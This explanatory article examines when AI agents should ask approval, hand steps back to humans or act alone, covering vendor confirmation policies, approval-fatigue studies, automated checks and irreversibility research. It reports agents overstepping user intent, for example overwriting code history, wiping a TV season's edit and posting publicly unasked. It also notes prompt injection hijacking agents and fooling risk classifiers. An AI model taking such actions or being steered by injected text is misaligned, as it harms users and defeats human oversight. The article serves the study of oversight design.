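# Which Steps an AI Agent Should Hand Back to a Human to Perform

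## Performing, approving and supervising a step

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions, either in software or, through a robot, in the physical world. In a typical software agent, a model receives a screenshot and outputs an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. An ordinary program performs the action and returns a new screenshot, and this repeats until the task ends. Such an agent can access the same websites, forms and accounts as the person it works for, so someone has to decide which steps the person will still perform.

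A step is a part of a task with its own start, end and effect, such as submitting a form or, for a surgical robot, cutting a duct. The agent can do a step itself, ask a person for approval before doing it, or stop and let the person do it, which is a hand-back (OpenAI's documents say "hand-off"). A confirmation policy is a set of written rules that assign steps to these options. A hand-back usually takes more of the person's time than an approval, so a policy that requires one needs a reason based on the step itself.

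### Securing an email account

Suppose a user suspects that someone else has been reading her email, and she tells an agent to secure the account. The job comes apart into roughly these steps:

1. Sign in to the account.
2. Read the recent sign-ins, the connected apps and the forwarding rules.
3. Work out which of them are not hers.
4. Delete a rule that sends copies of her mail to an unknown address.
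5. Revoke an unfamiliar app's access to the mailbox.
6. Change the password.

Reading the settings changes nothing, so the agent can do it alone without prior approval, though the user may check a log later. Signing in is a little different because the agent is then acting as the user, but if her instruction already allowed it, the agent has pre-approval and need not ask again. Pre-approval can also outlast one task. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing division, describes "persistent trust grants", in which a reviewer approves a pattern of operation once and later operations that fit the pattern go ahead. The reviewer decides in advance and may not foresee a case that later arises. AWS therefore advises tying each grant to a specific command or resource, and warns against grants that cover every future operation of a type.

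The agent might instead ask for approval before deleting the forwarding rule, by stating what it is about to do and waiting for an answer. Microsoft offers this as a prerelease feature called "human supervision" in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. A reviewer gets an email and types Yes or No to decide whether the agent proceeds. The agent can also use this channel to ask for missing information, which involves the user even less. For example, she might answer that the unfamiliar app is her calendar, and the agent then continues.

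Supervision with a veto reverses the default. The agent announces that it will delete the rule in thirty seconds and does so unless the user objects. This looks like approval when she is at her desk. If she is away, the agent goes ahead with the step, whereas Microsoft's version of approval stops the run when she doesn't answer within the time limit. Under weaker supervision, a person may have only an activity log and an emergency off switch, and nobody expects a decision from them at any particular moment.

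When an agent hands back a password change, it opens the form and stops. The user chooses, types and submits the new password, and the agent then resumes any remaining steps. A takeover is the same transfer, except that the user takes control without the agent asking. In a refusal, the agent declines the work and takes no further part, leaving the user to arrange it some other way. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, on an early browser-using agent, treats confirmation prompts, active monitoring and refusals of high-risk tasks as separate measures.

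### Reserved steps and failures

A reserved step is one that a rule assigns to a person in advance, however able the agent is. An agent may stop at a password form because the step is reserved, or because it cannot find the button or is unsure which of two accounts the user meant. These stops look identical on the screen, but those caused by failure or uncertainty should become rarer as agents improve, while a reserved step stays with the person until somebody rewrites the rule.

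Published schemes tend to blur this distinction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, the agent involves the user when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs approval. Later summaries keep different parts of that definition. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, the agent contacts the approver only when it meets a blocker it cannot resolve. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the approver gives the go-ahead in specified risk scenarios. A very capable agent would almost never stop under the survey's definition, but would still stop whenever the rules required it under the TrustX definition.

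The user and agent pass control back and forth most freely at the collaborator level. For that level, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how to decide what is best delegated to the user as an open design question. Designers cannot decide this from the agent's failures, which show only what it currently does badly.

### Levels of automation and stages of work

These distinctions are much older than language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and mechanical arms, and set out ten levels of control, from fully human to fully autonomous. In the wording that later work mostly uses, the computer offers no help at level one, and the person makes every decision and takes every action. The computer offers a full set of options at level two, a few at level three, and one at level four.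 At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six the person has a limited time to veto it. From level seven upward the computer acts first. It must then inform the person at level seven, informs them only if asked at level eight, informs them only if it decides to at level nine, and ignores them at level ten.

Approval and veto thus have their own places on the scale, but hand-back does not. It fits anywhere in the first four levels, where the computer does no more than advise. For example, an agent might suggest a strong password and leave the typing to the user. This reading depends on the scale's later wording. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the lowest levels of the original scheme had the person do everything until the computer took over to carry out the decision. That makes sense for undersea work,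 because an operator on the surface can't physically do the work on the seabed. But an email user can carry out the decision herself, an option the original scale had little reason to include.

Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished trading control, where either the person or the computer has the whole task for a while and then hands it over, from sharing control, where both work on the task at the same time. Both count as shared autonomy, the division of control over one machine between a person and a program. A hand-back is a trade. Sharing matters more for robots, where a surgeon and a program can steer one instrument together, than for an action like clicking "Submit", which seems hard to share.

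Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later provided the clearest tool for telling approval from hand-back. They divided the work a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and implementing the action. Each class can have its own level of automation. For the forwarding rule, acquisition is reading the list of rules, analysis is noticing that one address is strange, decision is choosing to delete the rule, and implementation is deleting it.

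With both approval and hand-back, the agent gathers and analyses information and proposes a step, and the person decides whether to take it. With approval, the agent then carries out the step, whereas with hand-back the person does. Deciding and acting call for different kinds of trust. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) points out that a person has to comply with a machine's proposal when it automates decisions, but has to rely on what the machine does when it automates action. A user who lets an agent delete a rule it has judged hostile accepts that judgment and also relies on the agent to delete that rule and not the one below it. If she deletes the rule herself, she no longer has to rely on the agent's execution, but she may still be complying with a bad analysis. Hand-back therefore protects her less than it first appears to when the agent has misread the situation.

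Handing a step back also creates work for the user. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can require them to coordinate in new ways. A user who returns to a half-finished task has to find out what the agent has already changed before she can sensibly take the next step.

Different steps of the same job can have different levels of automation. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) criticizes the ten-level scale for reducing the choice to one level, since a single line from human control to autonomy implies that more of one means less of the other. It proposes treating human control and automation as separate dimensions and aiming for high levels of both. In the email task, for example, an agent can do nearly all of the work while the user keeps complete control of the password.

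### OpenAI's three levels

The most explicit public confirmation policy of this kind is in OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers building agents that operate a browser or desktop. In June 2026 it sorted steps as follows.

| Level | What happens | Steps listed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off required | The agent stops and the user takes over | The final step of a password change; getting past a browser or website safety barrier, such as an HTTPS warning (the browser's alert about an insecure connection) or a paywall |
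| Always confirm | The agent asks immediately before the step, then performs it | Deleting local or cloud data; changing account permissions, sharing settings or lasting access such as API keys; solving CAPTCHAs; installing or running newly downloaded software, scripts or extensions; sending, posting or otherwise representing the user to others; subscribing to notifications or unsubscribing; confirming financial transactions; changing local system settings, including the computer's password; medical-care actions |
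| Pre-approval can be enough | The agent proceeds if the original instruction explicitly allows it, and otherwise asks right before the step | Signing in to a website that the user told the agent to open; granting permissions that the browser requests; getting through an age check; clicking past "are you sure?" warnings from third parties; uploading, moving or renaming files; putting code that the model wrote into tools or operating systems; sending sensitive data for a use the user specifically approved |

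For the email account, this means the agent signs in under pre-approval, reads and analyses alone, and asks before it deletes the forwarding rule or revokes the app. It can open the password form, but the user takes the final step. OpenAI also tells developers to have the agent finish the safe work first and ask only when the next action carries the risk. But OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as transmitting it, so the agent needs specific consent before it types a password, even if nobody has pressed "Submit".

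The list treats some similar steps differently. The agent hands the last step of changing a password to the user, but changing the computer's password is also listed among the steps that need only confirmation. The agent must hand a browser's HTTPS warning to the user, but it can proceed past a third party's "are you sure?" warning if an instruction given at the start covers it. A developer who wanted to apply the list strictly would have to decide which entry takes precedence.

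OpenAI's November 2026 guide no longer contains the list. It has a short section on running safely and refers developers to a separate page for approval requirements and human handoff. On 5 December 2026, that page still had all three levels and every example in them, but the text before them had changed. In June, OpenAI advised developers to treat the confirmation policy as part of product design. The newer text tells them to enforce the rules in the application and its execution environment, and to decide there whether to execute a request, pause for approval or hand control to the user. Instructions to the model complement those controls but do not replace them. If the model sends a batch of actions, the application should stop before the first one that needs confirmation. If the model writes a script, the checks belong in the functions the script can call, because one script can perform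 many actions.

This matters especially for reserved steps, because a rule that exists only in the model's instructions fails whenever the model doesn't follow it. AWS gives a related reason to sort steps by risk with fixed rules. If a language model did the sorting and read the same untrusted web page as the agent, hostile text on that page could lead it to mark a dangerous step as low-risk.

### Return of control

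Some vendors use similar words for arrangements that may involve no person. AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information* describes an option named "return of control" in Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building agents. Normally the agent passes the details it has gathered to code on Amazon's servers, which carries out the operation. With return of control, the agent returns the details to the developer's own application instead.

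That application can then show the request to a user, validate it, modify its parameters, reject it, or execute it at once. In AWS's *Handle computer use tool requests from agents in conversations*, the agent routinely sends its requests to use a computer tool to the application this way. Elsewhere, AWS presents return of control, alongside a yes-or-no "user confirmation", as a framework for human validation. It can serve as one, and a developer could build a true hand-back on top of it, but the feature itself determines only which program receives the function call.

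"Confirmation" can mislead in the same way. In one of OpenAI's November examples, an agent fills in a visitor badge form, and a confirmation routine allows it only to enter the name Mira and click one button. The routine is a few lines of code, and no person sees the request. This is an automated check, a second program or model that allows or blocks a step before it runs. OpenAI recommends a "human in the loop" for purchases, destructive actions and anything hard to reverse, but the term doesn't specify whether the human approves the step or performs it. The important question with any of these labels is who carries out the step.

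### Six questions about a step

OpenAI's list comes without a reason for each placement, and no single obvious feature accounts for it. Deleting data can be permanent and a medical action can do serious harm, yet both need only confirmation. Passwords go to the user for a reason that has more to do with control of the account than with the size of the possible damage. Six questions help to judge whether a given step belongs with a person:

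1. Can anyone undo it? The user can recreate a deleted forwarding rule in a minute, but she cannot recall the mail that the rule already sent out.
2. How bad is a failure, and would the person fail less often than the agent?
3. Does the step change who holds access, including what the agent itself can reach afterwards?
4. Does it touch a body? Nothing in an email account does, whereas a surgical robot's cut goes into tissue.
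5. Can the person do it, with the skill, attention and time available at that moment?
6. Must a person answer for it, because a law or a professional duty attaches to whoever performs the act?

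## What performing a step adds to approving it

All six questions assume that it matters whether the person performs a step or only approves it. The usual argument that it does matter goes like this:

1. People approve steps without paying attention to them.
2. A person who has to perform a step pays attention to it.
3. A person who pays attention catches errors.
4. So people should perform some steps themselves.

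There is good evidence that people approve carelessly. The next two premises are less certain, and the argument for hand-back would be weak if it had no other support. But having a person perform a step can also deny the agent a means of acting and make the person the author of the act. Neither benefit depends entirely on the person's attention.

### Approving without reading

The most direct evidence is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs commands or modifies files. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded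 whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused to approve their command. Auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode let through. Adding the testers' refusals to the check would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

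Testers also refused about 17% of the clearly dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is approval fatigue. But fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because testers approved about five in six of these commands even early in a session.

In real use, Anthropic found that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. A high approval rate alone proves little, since most of these commands are probably harmless. Plan reviews are more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they spotted a danger, but they evidently don't approve everything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission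 prompts.

The experiment's testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. A developer with a real database at stake might look harder, or might be in more of a hurry. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It sells the agent, it published the study to justify changing the default, and in the same post it advertises that business customers using auto mode ship about 25% more code contributions. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode probably didn't do that, because in Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the check wrongly blocked only 0.4%.

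In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behavior. But he points out that auto mode's check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, where hostile text in something the agent reads takes over its behavior.

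People catch a larger share of bad steps when bad steps are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The prompts used plain language, and 7 of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was traveling. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The last column below is the miss rate, the share of harmful or unwanted steps that a reviewer lets through.

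| Source | Reviewers | How common the bad steps were | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers who didn't know what the study measured | One prompt per session | 86.4% |
| Yan | 34 people who had to approve every action | 7 of 18 actions | 40.3% |
| scalex.dev | Players whom the game had warned about threats | About 34% of commands | About a third |

These mistakes differ in kind. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that action, they blocked about two-thirds of the overreach. The pattern still makes sense, because someone who has seen only harmless prompts for an hour expects the next one to be harmless too. Real work is more like that than like a game in which every third command is an attack, so Anthropic's figure is probably the better guide to everyday approval.

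Asking less often may not be enough to fix this. For another group in Yan's study, a model let 8 of the actions through and prompted participants about the other 10, including all 7 that overreached. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than the people who answered all 18 prompts. A third group wrote their own rules beforehand and mostly chose "ask". They saw about 11 prompts each and approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Participants spent only about eleven minutes on the whole study, so it can't show what fewer prompts would do over a working day.

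Software practitioners report similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them and surveyed another 115. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. In a smaller sample, reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 agent users read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. So the first premise is roughly true, though people save some of their attention for requests that look serious.

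### Doing a step and paying attention to it

Research on automation gives some support to the idea that acting keeps people alert. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, which then failed. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept, and the researchers thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing.

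Current agents leave people similarly passive. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) interviewed eight users and found that they sat in a "wait state" while the agent ran. Six were unsure when to check on it, even though they could take control of its screen. One said he would rather do the task himself than check every step.

But Endsley and Kiris automated the thinking about where to go, so their result is better evidence for keeping people in the decision than for having them press the final button. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the comparison closest to hand-back in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. Dark patterns are interface designs that trick people, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Each of 22 participants did eight web tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others, with one of 16 dark patterns in each task. They supervised by watching a recording,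 which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with what the agent did.

People reported no awareness of a dark pattern 59% of the time when they did the tasks themselves and 66% of the time when they supervised the agent. Several supervisors looked only at the item or tab the agent had picked. This fits the second premise, though the difference is small.

Outcomes, however, were better under supervision. Supervised runs avoided 10 of the 16 dark patterns more often than people working alone did, tied on 4 and did worse on 2. (Tang and colleagues write in the text that supervision did better in 14 of 16 tasks, which is right only if the ties count.) People working alone performed the step themselves, yet they avoided the trap of a pre-ticked box only a third of the time, compared with 80% under supervision. Tang and colleagues attribute the human failures to habit and quick scanning.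 Supervisors often avoided a dark pattern without identifying it, because they quit when the agent did something unexpected.

That result doesn't clearly favor supervision. Participants lost nothing by quitting, whereas a real user needs the purchase or the booking. The researchers had also chosen Operator because it avoided more of the traps than the other agents they tested. But the study does show that a person can click a button herself without looking at what she is clicking.

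In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave introductory programming tasks to computer science students, half with ChatGPT and half with ordinary web search, and analyzed the results of 55 of them. The ChatGPT group wrote better code, scoring 89% against the web search group's 69%. But they scored lower on a quiz about the work right afterwards, 41% against 53%, and the gap was about the same two days later. Students in both groups submitted the code themselves, but the web search group had worked out more of it on their own, which seems to be why they remembered it better. The quiz tested recall and not the ability to catch mistakes, but mistakes are hard to catch in code you haven't absorbed.

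Suppose a developer's agent isn't allowed to install software, so it writes a one-line command and asks her to run it. She pastes the command into her terminal and presses Enter without reading it. This counts as a hand-back, but it takes her longer than clicking "Approve" and involves no more thought.

Whether a person pays attention to a step handed back to them depends on what they have to contribute. Someone changing a password has to come up with one. Someone transferring money could be asked to enter the recipient and the amount from the invoice, which gives them a chance to notice that the agent had a different figure. But pasting a finished command takes only a keystroke. If the agent fills in everything and leaves only the last click, the person is still just approving the step.

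### When looking harder doesn't help

Users also need something informative to pay attention to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and users' files, and counts problems with user review as a factor in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information, because it showed a command but not what the command would do to their files. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` means approving whatever code is in that script, which a user can't learn by studying the prompt.

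Players of scalex.dev's game approved `npm run analyze`, the most-missed threat, 64.7% of the time. The command looks routine, but it runs a script stored in the project, which in this case sent data to an outside server. The agent's log displayed the script just above the prompt, so a player who read the log could have caught it. Players missed threats hidden behind familiar script names 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run malicious code. They also blocked a harmless command that clears out old build files 45% of the time.

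Having the person run the command herself doesn't improve any of this. She learns no more about what `npm run analyze` does by typing it than by approving it. Willison gives a worse case, in which a software package's instructions say to fetch some files with a second package before running the tests, and the second package is designed to steal data. He isn't sure how any version of auto mode could stop this. A developer working by hand might well follow the same instructions.

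Showing the effect of a step, such as which files will disappear or who will receive the data, would help an approver about as much as it would help someone performing the step. The third premise is therefore true only when the person performing the step can see the error, and a better approval prompt could provide much of what people hope to get from hand-back.

### Withholding and authorship

Performing a step can keep a means of action from the agent, even if the person gives the step little thought. If an email user types her new password while half asleep, the agent still doesn't learn it, provided it can't read what she types. If performing a step only secured the person's attention, the case for handing steps back would be weak.

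Withholding rights from an agent protects against what it might do later, and much less against the current step. The developer who pastes a command with administrator rights hasn't given those rights to the agent, so it can't use them again without her. But the command still does everything the agent wrote into it. In the survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% said they would never grant an agent root access, meaning full control of the machine. One interviewee would probably change system settings himself, and another preferred to ask the agent the reason for a deletion and, if it was justified, do it himself.

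The other thing that performance can add is authorship: the act is the person's own, and she experiences it that way. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested the experience with 13 people at a simulated autopilot. Whenever another aircraft appeared on the flight path, someone had to choose a new heading, dial it in and press a button to engage it. The researchers compared four arrangements:

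- The participant chose the heading, dialed it in and engaged it.
- The computer chose the heading, and the participant dialed it in and engaged it.
- The computer chose and dialed, and the participant only pressed the button.
- The computer did everything while the participant watched.

Participants rated how strongly they had caused the maneuver. They also estimated the delay between the engagement and its result, which people tend to judge as shorter when they feel they caused the result. On both measures, the sense of agency fell with each increase in automation. People felt more like the cause when they dialed in the computer's heading than when they pressed one button, even though the computer had made the decision in both cases. This difference is almost the same as the one between hand-back and approval. The finding fits with experiments reviewed in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*,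 where people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves.

The effect isn't universal. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) had people follow a moving target with a joystick while a program helped to varying degrees. Their sense of agency rose with the amount of help and fell only once automation passed 90%. People apparently also feel in control when a machine helps them perform well. Performing the final step doesn't guarantee a feeling of authorship, either. ChatGPT users in Bergh and Vassar's experiment said only 45% of the code they submitted was their own, compared with 81% in the other group.

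It's also unclear whether a stronger sense of agency makes people perform better, which Berberian and colleagues left to future work. Who performs the act may still matter, because a law or a profession can require a particular person to do it, regardless of her sense of agency.

### Why not rely on automated checks?

Someone could accept all of this and still argue the opposite, that if people refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and a program blocks 89%, the program should check more and people should do less.

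Real sessions show a similar pattern. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since users choose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work. Still, it doesn't suggest that approving every command is safer.

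For most steps the objection is right. Permission prompts for every shell command are a bad safeguard, and turning them into hand-backs would be worse, because the user would have to paste every command. The experiment doesn't settle what to do with the remaining steps, though, because it compared a program with people who were approving commands. None of the testers had to work out the dangerous command or enter any part of it. They might have done better if they had, but given how people handled pre-ticked boxes, we can't assume they would have matched the program.

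In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR", meaning tidy a proposed code change, and the agent might take that as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Better detection of dangerous commands can't fully solve this, because the missing information is what the user wanted. If the user overwrites the history herself, knowing what the command does, nobody has to guess whether she wanted it. A careful approval would also settle the question, but people tend not to approve carefully.

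An automated check also cannot keep anything from the agent or make a human the author of the agent's work. When a check correctly allows an agent to change a password, the agent ends up knowing the password.

Anthropic's own product still sends some steps to people. Auto mode has "hard denies" for actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside party, which its check is designed never to approve. Anthropic says a user who wants to take one of these actions has to switch out of auto mode or run the command herself. This is close to a reserved step, except that she can switch modes. The company also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

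That last piece of advice seems to conflict with a study in which so few testers noticed a dangerous command, but it makes more sense if people can be careful about a small number of requests that they understand. Users reject 39% of plans, and the participants in Tang and colleagues' study almost always examined the agent's work when it explicitly asked them to, for instance before placing an order. An automated check can handle the routine decisions. The few steps left for the person should be ones where she has something to contribute, or where the agent shouldn't have the means to act. If the agent handed back fifty steps in a session, people would probably stop paying attention to them, as they do with permission prompts.

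## Irreversibility

Steps that nobody can undo are the obvious candidates for the few that a person should perform. A step is reversible if someone can restore the previous state, or reach another state the user would accept instead, in time for it to matter and without unacceptable expense, effort or harm.

Whether a step can be undone depends on who is trying to undo it. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) describe a robot arm that pushes an object off a table. They call the resulting state irreversible because the arm can't get the object back, but a person could pick it up in seconds. The rest of the definition also depends on circumstances, as four common steps show.

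| Step | What can restore the earlier state | When that stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a backed-up file | The backup | The backup is older than the latest work, the agent deleted it as well, or the user needs the file before she can restore it |
| Sending an email | A short delay in the mail program before the message leaves | The message leaves, after which the sender can only correct it or apologize |
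| Publishing a secret | For a password or API key, a new one that makes the old one useless | Someone uses the old one first, or the secret is something like a medical record, which has no replacement |
| Paying by bank transfer | The bank stops the payment, or the recipient returns it | The recipient has spent the money or refuses |

Any list of irreversible action types is only approximate, because whether an action can be undone also depends on the circumstances. If an agent pays an invoice twice, an honest supplier will probably refund the money, but a fraudster won't. A deadline can also make a loss irreversible. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season. Even if the editors still had the raw footage, they could hardly redo months of work in the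 few weeks before release.

### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gives the classic economic argument for caution about irreversible decisions. It considers whether to develop a piece of land now or preserve it, when development is permanent and the value of preservation is uncertain. The same reasoning applies to deleting data.

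Suppose an agent is tidying a company's storage and finds an old customer archive. Deleting it saves 10 this month and 10 next month. There is a one-in-five chance that a client will need the archive next month, in which case having it is worth 80. Otherwise it is worth nothing. The company will know by the start of next month, and it has three options:

- Delete the archive now: 10 + 10 = 20.
- Decide now to keep it for good: 0.2 × 80 = 16.
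- Keep it for a month and then decide: 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10 = 24.

Waiting is better than either of the first two options, because the company can then keep the archive if the client needs it and delete it if not. If the company considered only those two options, it would delete the archive. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines the option value as the expected value of the best choice made after learning, minus the value of the best choice made on expectations alone. Next month's best choice is worth 24 on average if the company makes it after learning. If the company has to choose beforehand, the better choice is to keep the archive, which is worth 16. The option value is therefore 8. It can never be negative, and it doesn't depend on the company being risk-averse. OECD's *Quasi-option value* instead subtracts the value of the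 best immediate commitment. Here that is deletion, worth 20, so the result is 24 − 20 = 4.

Waiting helps only if the company learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. If an agent pauses for an hour before deleting a folder and nobody reads the notice, the pause achieves nothing. Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD's example is global warming, which continues while governments gather information. In the hacked email account, the forwarding rule leaks more mail every hour, so the agent has good reason to delete the rule quickly.

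A backup that can restore the archive is better still, because the company can delete the archive now, save 10 this month, and make the same informed choice next month. That's worth 10 + 24 = 34, less the cost of the copy. These sums are the same whether the agent or an employee deletes the archive.

### Computing reversibility

The company in the example knew that deletion was final. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings would have to work out which actions can't be undone. Researchers have tried to develop ways for agents to do this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards.

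Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily an agent can get from one state, *x*, to another, *y*:

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N}\right]$$

*N* is the number of steps the agent needs to reach *y* if it follows the strategy π, and the formula uses the best strategy. If γ is 1, *R* is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching *y*. If γ is below 1, a slow return counts less than a quick one.

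The simplest penalty for an irreversible step is 1 minus the reachability of the earlier state. But this treats all permanent changes alike. Once an agent has broken one vase, it can't get back to the state with every vase intact, so it already has the maximum penalty and may as well break the rest. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all possible states *s*, comparing the current state *c* with a baseline *b*:

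$$d=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(b;s)-R(c;s),\,0\big)$$

Two vases have four possible states: both intact, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. An agent can reach all four while both vases are intact. After it breaks the left vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 3/4.

Krakovna and colleagues tested these penalties in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route left the box stuck in a corner. With the simple penalty, the agent took that route because it couldn't exactly restore the starting arrangement whichever way it pushed the box. With relative reachability, it took a longer route that left the box movable.

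The choice of baseline caused other problems. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from a belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be smashed, because it would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both results. But this baseline fails in a moving car, where doing nothing leads to a crash, and the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee because a spill is compared with a crash.

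Relative reachability also leaves out much of what a user cares about. It gives every state the same weight, so losing access to many trivial states can outweigh losing one irreplaceable file. It accounts for the time needed to return to a state, but not the money or other resources required. Computing it exactly requires comparing all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is intractable for anything more complex than a grid world.

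*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) trains a model to predict which of two observations from the same run came first, which avoids having to list the states. An egg is always whole before it is broken, so the model learns to predict that order with confidence, which suggests an irreversible step in between. If a door is open before it is closed about as often as the reverse, the model can only guess, and the change is probably reversible.

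But a fixed order may only reflect a habit. If a support team always closes a ticket after replying and never reopens one, closing it will look permanent even though reopening takes one click. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) makes the more general criticism that the estimate depends on what the agent happened to do. It also objects to the method's fixed time window and single threshold for blocking actions, and points out that the method never undoes anything.

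Their own method records how often the agent returns to a state within a set number of moves. It also puts the agent back one step when an action turns out much worse than expected. In a small grid world with a cliff, the method reduced falls off the cliff by more than 99.8%, and they attribute most of the reduction to the rollback, based on their tests. That isn't surprising, since a simulator can always put the agent back, whereas an agent that has sent an email to the wrong client can't take it back.

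Xie and colleagues ask a person instead. If an agent can't recover from a state, it can't recover from any state that follows, so a binary search can find the moment it got stuck with only a few questions. In their harder tasks, the agent needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps of training. Newer work includes *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without someone resetting their surroundings, and *PERMANENCE*, a small project that trains language models to predict whether an action is recoverable in simulated file systems, code repositories and databases. In *PERMANENCE*, the same action can get a different rating depending on the state. A simulator contains everything that determines the answer, but an agent can't tell from a screenshot of a payment form whether the recipient is honest.

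### Magentic-UI's guard

Designers of software agents usually settle for something cruder. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files, has a guard against actions that are irreversible or potentially harmful. As Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe it, the guard works like this:

1. The developer labels each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is "always", clicking a button is "maybe" and scrolling is "never".
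2. When the agent proposes an action labeled "never", the action runs.
3. When it proposes one labeled "always", the user gets a prompt and approves or rejects it.
4. When the label is "maybe", a second language model judges whether the action needs the user's approval. If the model decides that it doesn't, the action runs.

The model in the last step has to make many of the difficult judgments, because "Next page" and "Pay now" are both clicks. The fixed labels are also sometimes wrong. For example, a user gets a prompt when the agent uploads a file to her own private storage, even though she can easily remove it. One unnecessary prompt does little harm, but many add to approval fatigue. If the model wrongly clears a click, no human reviews the action before it happens.

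Each of these paths ends in approval or automatic execution, so none hands the step back to the user. Magentic-UI does have the user perform some steps, but for reasons other than irreversibility. The user may complete a CAPTCHA or help when the agent is stuck, and the system's instructions require the agent to try everything else before asking. In one of Mozannar and colleagues' examples, an employee booking a shuttle enters her own payment details.

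### When agents misjudge what they can undo

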